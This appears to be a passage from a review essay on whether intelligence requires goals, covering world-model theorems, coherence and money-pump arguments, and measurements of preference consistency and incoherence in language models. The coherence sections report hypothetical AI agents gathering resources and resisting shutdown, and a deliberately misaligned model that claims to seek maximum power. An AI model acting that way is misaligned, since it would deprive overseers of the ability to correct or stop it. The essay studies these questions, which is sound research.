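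In Chollet's definition, the score is part of the task. He does assume that the system's "goal" (his quotation marks) is to produce highly skilled programs, but he does not try to model why it should pursue that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that under Chollet's, it does not matter whether a system sets its own goals. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether doing well at prompted tasks is enough.

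Chollet thinks a fair test of intelligence should assume some background knowledge, including the concept of a goal. People seem to be born expecting some objects to be agents that act to achieve goals, and if they see one object follow another, they may infer a chase. A system could need this concept to solve a puzzle without having any goals itself.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Even this weaker claim challenges the argument that intelligence requires goals. If a system can show intelligence by learning efficiently to a standard someone else sets, then intelligence requires a standard of success but not necessarily a goal of the system's own.

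The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to a different assumption, that intelligent behaviour depends on internal descriptions of the world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reported a series of mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from many activities running in parallel. Each activity connected perception directly to action and interacted little with the others, and no central system collected information and made plans.

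Someone watching such a robot might say it was trying to get down the corridor without hitting anyone, even if no part of it stored a description of that goal. The robots therefore count against the strong claim that intelligence requires goals in the form of inner states with content, but not against the weak claim, since their behaviour still tended towards certain outcomes. Brooks wanted his machines to have a purpose and to switch between several goals.

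Getting around an office is also a modest form of intelligence. Brooks's position was less extreme than its reputation, too. A later historical review with the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him complaining that critics often thought he advocated no representation at all.

### Supplied goals and own goals

A system can do well by some standard without aiming to meet it. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, someone tosses two coins each round and the player guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so a box that always prints "1" wins about half the rounds, and no player can expect to do better. Winning or losing doesn't affect what the box prints.

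The box does badly if the coins change. If each coin now lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds, and exactly one head in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The box now wins 18% of the time, while a player that keeps count soon switches to guessing two and then wins 81% of the time.

To succeed in many environments, a system has to change what it does when the actions that bring success change. The devaluation and degradation experiments test for something close to this in rats. So the premise that success requires being directed at the goal is false for a single narrow task, but much more plausible for the broad success Legg and Hutter had in mind.

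Even so, the goal may be the evaluator's or the user's rather than the agent's. In Russell's definition, the objectives are the entity's own. The psychologist Robert Sternberg similarly defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. The formula for Υ, by contrast, scores every agent by the reward the environment provides. A brilliant agent that wanted something else and ignored the reward could get a low score.

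A system **follows a supplied goal** if the goal is part of its input and changing that input redirects its behaviour. It **has a goal of its own** if some outcome continues to direct its behaviour whatever goal people supply.

A car's navigation system plans a route to any address the driver enters, and without an address it isn't trying to get anywhere. A taxi driver also goes where her passengers ask, but she wants the fare, which is also why she waits outside the station between trips and turns away passengers who can't pay. The two might choose the same route to the same hotel, so one journey wouldn't show the difference.

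Following instructions could also be a system's own goal. Such a system might seek out requests instead of only responding to them, or resist anyone who tried to stop it from carrying them out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about which goal a system has from how intelligent it is. The thesis is sometimes mistaken for an answer to whether intelligence requires goals, but it leaves open whether an intelligent system must have one.

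The Quanta Magazine column questions whether a machine could become generally intelligent first and receive its goals afterwards. It argues that human intelligence is deeply connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating them. It suggests that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

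This is a serious objection to the idea of intelligence without goals, but the evidence comes from one species, whose ancestors needed food and safety long before they could reason. Language models have since shown that a system can take up a new task from one sentence of instructions, which makes it more plausible that goals could be supplied from outside. But these models are not a clear counterexample, because they learned from text written by people who had goals.

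### What competence at supplied goals requires

Much research on general-purpose systems assumes that the goal comes from outside the system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), for instance, takes the task as given by someone else, while the agent has to work out what its environment is like.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if a system is good enough at a wide range of goals that other people give it, its policy contains an accurate world model. This holds for any architecture and training method.

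The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues make harder goals by putting simple ones in sequence and joining sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to pick the option that is more likely to work. The **goal depth** n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

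A **goal-conditioned agent** is a policy that takes in a goal as well as the history so far and returns an action. Its **failure rate** δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

agent's chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume only this level of competence and do not require the agent to be rational or have consistent preferences.

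Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By giving the agent goals and recording its choices, an observer can estimate P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With goals of depth 51, the error is at most

√[ 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.105,

and with goals of depth 501 it is at most

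√[ 0.5 / (500 × 0.9) ] ≈ 0.033.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 could fall far short of the best possible agent, but if it stayed within that rate for goals up to depth 4,501, its policy would still determine P to within 0.033. For rare events, the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. When P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the permitted error is about 0.0067, more than six times P. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without having learned much about unlikely outcomes.

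### How either-or goals reveal the model

Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door. Each push opens it with probability 0.7, and the door then swings shut so that the robot can try again. An observer who does not know this probability gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Over its next ten pushes, the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must first step left to choose "at most" or right to choose "more than", so its first move shows the observer which it has chosen.

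The robot can't make the door open more or less often, so all it can do is choose the likelier option. The chances are:

| r | at most r openings | more than r openings | better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 7, so the observer estimates 7 out of 10, or 0.7. More pushes would allow a finer estimate, which is why deeper goals reveal a more accurate model.

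An agent's mistakes make the switch harder to locate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could step either way at r = 6 or r = 7, because in both rows the worse option has more than half the chance of the better one. It would still have to step right at r = 5 and left at r = 8, so the observer could place the switch only somewhere from 6 to 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

Immediate goals do not reveal how likely an action is to work. If the goal is to have the door open at the next step, and the robot can push or pull, it only needs to pick whichever works more often. It would push whether the chances of success were 0.7 for pushing and 0.2 for pulling, or 0.9 and 0.8. The robot only has to compare one action with the other, rather than compare a probability with a fraction such as 7/10, as it must for the goals about ten pushes.

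Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at immediate goals, no procedure can even partly determine its environment's transition probabilities from its policy. A reflex that turns a mouse towards the smell of cheese can therefore work well without a world model.

The researchers also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, but every agent still failed completely at some goals, so no useful limit on the failure rate held across all goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could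 see all of it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two options. Its chance of success would always be at least half that of the better option, but its first move would reveal nothing.

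Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that do not randomise, much simpler goals are enough. At the sticky door, the observer could ask for either three openings in a row or one failure. The chances are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect agent tries for the openings. If the observer asks for four openings instead of three, their chance falls to 0.240, and the agent tries for the failure. These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

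The result for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can achieve these goals by moving at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and only its first move has to reflect the probabilities. Cifuentes points out that an agent might then achieve a goal without knowing it. The result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and it might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

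### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because the observer supplies the goal, the theorem cannot show that the agent has one when nobody supplies it. Coherence arguments instead try to derive a goal from the consistency of an agent's choices.

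The theorem also does not show that a system with a world model must have a goal. If anything, it suggests that a system's knowledge is neutral between goals. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A robot could use the same model equally well to open the door or to keep it shut.

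The theorem is a problem for Brooks's view but does not refute it. Richens and colleagues take it to rule out general competence over long horizons without a world model. But the proof shows only that the policy contains the information in such a model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that any separate part of it represents the door or the goal. A robot built from many parallel activities could meet the theorem's conditions if those activities together produced the right choices.

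Broad success requires a system to pursue goals when it has them, and success at deep goals requires a world model, but neither result shows that the system must have a goal of its own.

### Systems that only predict

Language models are a practical test of this conclusion. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Zhu notes that this objective was not designed to teach a model how the world works, but that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences.

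A single training objective, predicting the next sentence, can teach a model to predict both actions, as a policy does, and their results, as a world model does. In the text "The door is locked. She turns the key. The door opens," the model predicts an action when it predicts the second sentence from the first, and the result of that action when it predicts the third from the first two.

A model trained only to predict what comes next can continue the record of a chess game with plausible moves, but the goal of winning comes from the record. If the earlier moves are full of beginners' mistakes, the best prediction may be another mistake. The same model can reproduce behaviour directed at very different goals, and changing the prompt is enough to switch between them.

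The model might still have the goal of predicting accurately. A system with that goal would have reason to make events easier to predict, for example by producing repetitive text that it could continue without error. Training on finished documents gives the model no practice at this, because its predictions don't change what comes next in the document. Prediction can therefore be the training objective without being the model's goal. This leaves open whether the model has desires in some other sense.

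This reasoning about pure text predictors doesn't carry over to the agents that companies build from them. Developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning, where the model's actions affect what happens next and how much reward it receives. That training can favour policies directed at outcomes.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" deliberately designed to have no goals. It would have two main parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would explain the world rather than act in it to please or imitate people. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

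If such a system worked, it would be highly capable without having goals of its own, and the claim that intelligence requires them would be false. The theorem about world models does not rule out such a system, because it does not imply that a system with a world model must pursue anything. But the 2025 paper set out a design, so it can show that the idea is coherent but not yet that people can build such a system with the capability they want.

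Critics reply that a useful predictor may still become part of a system that pursues goals. A user could ask which plan is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the first step, report the result and ask again. The user and the predictor together would then be pursuing a goal, and a short program could replace the user. This would take little extra work, since an accurate world model is enough to work out a policy for any well-defined objective. The predictor would still be an example of intelligence without goals of its own, because the goal is supplied from outside, but that would do little to reassure people worried about what the combined system does.

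Predictions can also change the outcomes they describe. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A training process that scored forecasts by what happened after publication could come to favour self-fulfilling answers, and the system might end up directed at making the world predictable. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested in 2017 that a question-answering system be scored only when nobody had read its answer. This removes the incentive, because an unread answer cannot influence anything, but it limits the training data to questions that people can resolve without the system's help.

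Scientific research may be the hardest part of the proposal to keep free of goals. Besides explaining data, researchers choose which experiment to run next and which calculation is worth the time. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that can make such choices will outperform systems that cannot. A Scientist AI that selected its own experiments would be directed at gaining information, which is a goal in the weak sense, though a narrower one than making money or staying in operation. People could make those choices themselves, but the research would probably go more slowly, and competitors might not accept the same delay.

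## Does consistent choice imply a goal?

The coherence argument is an attempt to infer a goal from the pattern of a system's choices. In outline, others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent, and a sufficiently capable agent will prevent this, so it will act as if it were maximising a utility function. Alignment researchers have often added that such an agent would pursue its goal relentlessly, gather resources and resist being switched off.

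### The money pump

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay one coin to swap a painting for one she prefers, and she starts with A. A dealer can then make her three offers:

1. She gives up A and a coin for C.
2. She gives up C and a coin for B.
3. She gives up B and a coin for A.

She has the painting she started with and three fewer coins. Since she still has the same preferences, the dealer can begin again, and ten rounds will cost her 30 coins. Philosophers call this a money pump. They call her plan **dominated**, because refusing every offer would have been better in one respect she cares about and worse in none. If she ranked the paintings A, B, C, from best to worst, the dealer could not lead her back to A with fewer coins, because one of the trades would require her to pay for a painting she liked less.

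The argument also assumes that capable agents will avoid such losses. The usual reason is that an agent much more intelligent than people could spot any exploitable inconsistency in itself that they could. That is plausible where the losses are large. But removing an inconsistency takes effort, and an agent might sensibly leave one alone if nobody was offering the trades that exploit it.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

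The step from consistency to a utility function usually relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, each of which yields certain outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
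- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

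An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if an observer can give each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. To find the numbers, the observer sets the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0, then looks for a gamble between A and C that the person likes exactly as much as B. If that gamble has a 70% chance of A, the utility of B is 0.7. The observer can now predict choices the person has not yet faced. A gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has a utility of 0.6. One with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C has a utility of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the person should choose the second gamble.

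The theorem does not imply that the person calculates anything, or that the utilities cause the choices.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah objected that maximising some utility function is too easy to be evidence of a goal. For example, a robot that only twitches left or right can produce eight possible histories in three twitches. If it goes left, right, right, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, which makes the robot a perfect maximiser. The same construction works for any behaviour.

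*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research organisation AI Impacts, also concedes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and does not logically require goal-directedness.

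Under this construction, even the collector's choices can be consistent. If she ranks whole histories instead of paintings, she may most prefer the history in which she pays to trade in a circle.

The philosopher John Broome imagined a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because the Alps frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when offered only home or the Alps, he chooses the Alps, because staying at home would be cowardly. His choices look circular until an observer treats staying at home after turning down a climb as a different option from simply staying at home.

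An observer can always draw further distinctions of this kind, so behaviour alone never proves that preferences are inconsistent. The observer first has to decide which differences between situations may matter to the agent.

### Restoring some content

One reply to Shah is to let utilities depend only on outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world where each action has one certain result and utility depends on the state of the world at some final time. Under these assumptions, consistency rules out some behavior.

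Suppose a robot can put a box on the table or on the floor, whether it starts in the kitchen or in the hall. It chooses the table when it starts in the kitchen and the floor when it starts in the hall. If utility depends only on where the box ends up, no utility function makes both choices strictly best. The robot maximises utility only if the table and the floor have equal value, and then every other policy would do just as well.

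But this restriction assumes much of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove. An agent that cares only about how things end up is directed at outcomes by definition. Many people also care about how a result comes about, including whether someone had to break a promise to get it, and that isn't irrational.

Another reply is to require a simple utility function. Shah's function for the robot explains nothing, because writing it down requires a complete record of what the robot did. For 1,000 random twitches, that record is 1,000 bits long, and the first 999 twitches don't help predict the last. By contrast, "it is trying to win" is a short description that helps predict thousands of a chess program's moves.

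Requiring the utility function to be simple rules out the random robot but not a machine that always prints the letter A, since a utility of 1 for each printed A is very simple. To find out whether printing A is the machine's goal, someone would still have to jam the paper or swap the keys and see whether the machine adapted.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Shah by arguing that coherence pushes systems towards goals, which is a weaker claim than saying it logically guarantees them. Training can exert this pressure. Suppose developers train an artificial trader and score it by the money it holds at the end of each day. Every trip around the collector's circle costs it three coins, so training will favour policies that make fewer trips.

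This is a good reason to expect consistency about money. But it works because the developers chose to score an outcome, and the theorem only describes the result. Training also discourages only mistakes that lower the score, so the trader could keep circular preferences about paintings it never had a chance to trade.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the results that alignment researchers had cited and concluded that none of them shows that agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated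 policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pumps supply the missing link to exploitation, but they rest on assumptions of their own. Thornley thinks the weak point is completeness. An agent that does not prefer either of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a **preferential gap**, meaning that it does not rank them against each other at all. A small improvement to one option shows the difference:

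- Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11.
- Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent begins with the egg and a dollar, and the dealer offers the album for both. The agent may accept, since it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. The dealer then offers the egg for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg but has lost the dollar.

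Unlike the collector, this agent never had to make the losing trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. It has no preference between those two, so keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences.

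The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but he assumes completeness when arguing for the other three, so those arguments do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. They count any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some particular way to avoid harming itself in some particular way. Such results exist, but they support a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

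An observer who saw only the agent's dealings with this dealer might conclude that it ranked the album first, but on another day it might keep the egg and the dollar. The agent can therefore avoid exploitation without having the same ranking on every occasion, which could be useful. For example, Thornley has elsewhere proposed training artificial agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they would have no reason to spend resources on preventing shutdown.

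### Consistent answers from language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing language models choose consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented pairs of these to 23 models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

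They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match the answers, the closer the answers are to a single ranking.

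The fit improved as models became larger. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

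Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems, some of them disturbing, had emerged in these models. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Shah's objection does not apply to the experiment, because the utilities attach to described outcomes and a random chooser would have failed the test. But a model can give consistent answers without having a goal. A model that knew the heights of 500 mountains could say which of any two was higher without its answers ever forming a cycle, and we would not infer that it wanted height. Text written by people contains much information about which outcomes they prefer, and a model could use that to produce a consistent ranking too.

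Researchers disagree about how much the ranking depends on the way the questions are asked. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and inserted them into long software-engineering records. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version remained highly correlated across these changes.

But all of these versions still forced a choice. A model that is indifferent, or has a preferential gap, must still pick an answer, and its pick may depend on faint associations with the words. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether survey answers reflect stable properties of a model or only the design of the survey. When they added a neutral option to the comparison of lives from different countries, GPT-4o chose it every time, according to Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026)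 in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. The ten-to-one ratio may therefore be weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do if it could treat the lives as equal.

Graham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar improved one of the options. A model that picks A over B should also pick a better version of A over B, but models at every level of capability often didn't.

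Even a stable ranking would imply a goal only if it affected what the model does. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), stated preferences often diverge from behaviour in both people and language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to use models' measured preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines choices between real-world tasks instead of stated preferences, and cites another 2026 study of such choices that found only moderate internal coherence. The evidence for consistency is thus strongest where models answer short questions about outcomes, and weaker where the outcome might have motivated them to act.

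### Errors that follow no pattern

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, from 2023, holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, well-known humans, non-human beings and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings measure people's impressions, and people may know more about the conflicting things that a large company does than about those a beetle does.

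Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, measured the errors of language models instead. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its attempts scatter around that average. **Error-incoherence** is variance divided by total error. Suppose four models each make four attempts at a question whose answer is 10:

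| model | answers | bias² | variance | error | error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| scattered | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| older | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| newer | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The steady and scattered models are equally inaccurate, but only the steady one makes the same mistake every time. The newer model's answers vary as much as the older one's, but its lower bias makes it more accurate and raises its error-incoherence. So higher error-incoherence does not by itself mean that a model is less consistent.

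Hägele and colleagues adapted this split to each of their tasks, which included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs that automated tests could check, and questions about AI safety. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because longer attempts at the same question were also considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Long reasoning may cause the incoherence, or a model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong.

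Larger models were not consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, with considerable noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as a sign that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

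Averaging several attempts helped, as theory predicts. Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n but leaves the bias, the consistent part of the error, unchanged. Averaging four such attempts by the older model in the table would cut its variance from 1 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 0.2 to 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06. Averaging is impractical, however, for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

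Hägele and colleagues expect from these results that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support the prediction that failures will be inconsistent better than they support any conclusion about goals. A novice at chess may blunder differently in every game while trying to win all of them, and a good poker player bluffs unpredictably because it helps her win. Consistent errors don't establish that a system has a goal. A model that always names the wrong capital of Australia is probably just misinformed.

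Measuring bias also requires a target that somebody has specified. For open-ended safety questions with no single correct answer, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They also believed that their tasks had well-chosen objectives. They worry that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, bias would come to dominate as the system became more capable, which is the case that concerns alignment researchers most.

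### Tests on later models

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues disputed the Hot Mess study's measure. In their analysis, most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. They also argue that variation is poor evidence of incoherence when a question is ambiguous or a model has no preference between the answers.

They therefore wrote 175 short questions in which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p of the answers falls into each position, the spread is the entropy

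H = −Σ p × ln(p).

Twenty compatible answers give 0, a split of 19 to 1 gives about 0.20, and an even split between two positions gives about 0.69.

Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06. Models that researchers had deliberately misaligned by training them on narrow data did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. Asked about goals its developers had not intended, it claimed in one answer to strive for maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. It had also become somewhat worse at arithmetic problems, so general damage may explain part of the result, but other narrowly trained models became less coherent without getting worse at arithmetic. Researchers who say that such a model "has"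 a misaligned goal need to explain which of its answers they mean.

The low scores of the ordinary models do not contradict the finding about long reasoning. Graham and colleagues used short questions without tools, and they turned reasoning off or kept it low wherever they could. As they acknowledge, many of their questions also have answers that ordinary training encourages, which could favour the commercial models. Their measure was also not meant to detect goals. A model that always said it had no goals would count as perfectly coherent on that question.

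## What makes a goal the system's own

Someone who sees a chess program move its queen out of danger will probably say that it wants to keep the queen. Consistent play does not settle whether this is literally true. Interpretationists hold that the program has this goal if assuming that it does predicts its moves well enough. Representationalists require an inner state that stands for the goal and helps to cause the moves. Defenders of learned function add that this state must have gained its role through the system's history, usually through learning.

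### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires

Dennett calls his method of prediction the **intentional stance**. It has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it should believe, given its situation and the information it can get.
3. Work out what it should want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

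With a chess program, the beliefs are about the rules and the position, and the desire is to win. If a knight attacks the program's queen and the program has no better move, it will move the queen. Anyone who knows chess can predict this without seeing the code. The alternatives take longer or need more knowledge. One could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace currents through the chips, or take the design stance and rely on how the designers meant the program to work, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set.

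Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to language models in 2025. In their formulation, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

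An observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore describe beliefs and desires as a package deal for interpretationists.

People also see minds where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which participants watched triangles and circles move about and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding. Interpretationism does not imply that they were right, because having the impression of a mind is not the same as successfully predicting behavior. Someone who thought ELIZA cared about her would expect it to ask after her troubles the following week,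 and it would not. But Freire and colleagues warn that better performance by a chatbot might only strengthen the illusion.

### Thermostats, lookup tables and puppets

The intentional stance also predicts what a thermostat will do. If the thermostat believes that the room is at 17°C and wants it to be at 20°C, it will switch the heater on. Critics conclude that interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires to far too many things. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple believer, near the bottom of a scale with no sharp lower limit. A stricter interpretationist can reply that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must help us predict something we could not predict as easily without them. Adding a desire doesn't help anyone who already knows that the thermostat's switch closes below 20°C, but it makes a chess program's moves much easier to predict, even for someone who has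 read the code.

This reply seems to make a system's goals depend on whether the observer can predict it in some other way. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to mention desires, even to predict people. Dennett answered that such a being would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order the same shares by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and only someone who knows what she wants can see what these different movements have in common.

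In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. After each remark from a person, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Someone who attributed beliefs and desires to the machine could predict its remarks as well as a person's. Yet the machine only looks up its replies, and Block concluded that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

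Nobody could build this machine, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^500 possible exchanges of 500 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that talks well about new subjects must therefore work out some of its answers, and an interpretationist can treat good conversation as evidence that it does. But Block's argument is about what it takes to have a mind, so it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine. Some interpretationists accept that it would have beliefs. Others exclude systems that merely retrieve stored answers, and so concede that behaviour isn't all that matters.

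Suppose a hidden operator moves a lifelike puppet by radio. The puppet crosses the room, opens the fridge and takes out a drink. We could predict all of this by supposing that the puppet is thirsty, but if anyone wants the drink, it is the operator. An interpretationist can reply that the pattern of behaviour belongs to the puppet and the operator together, since the puppet collapses when someone cuts the radio link. This reply seems right, but predictive success alone did not tell us which system to interpret.

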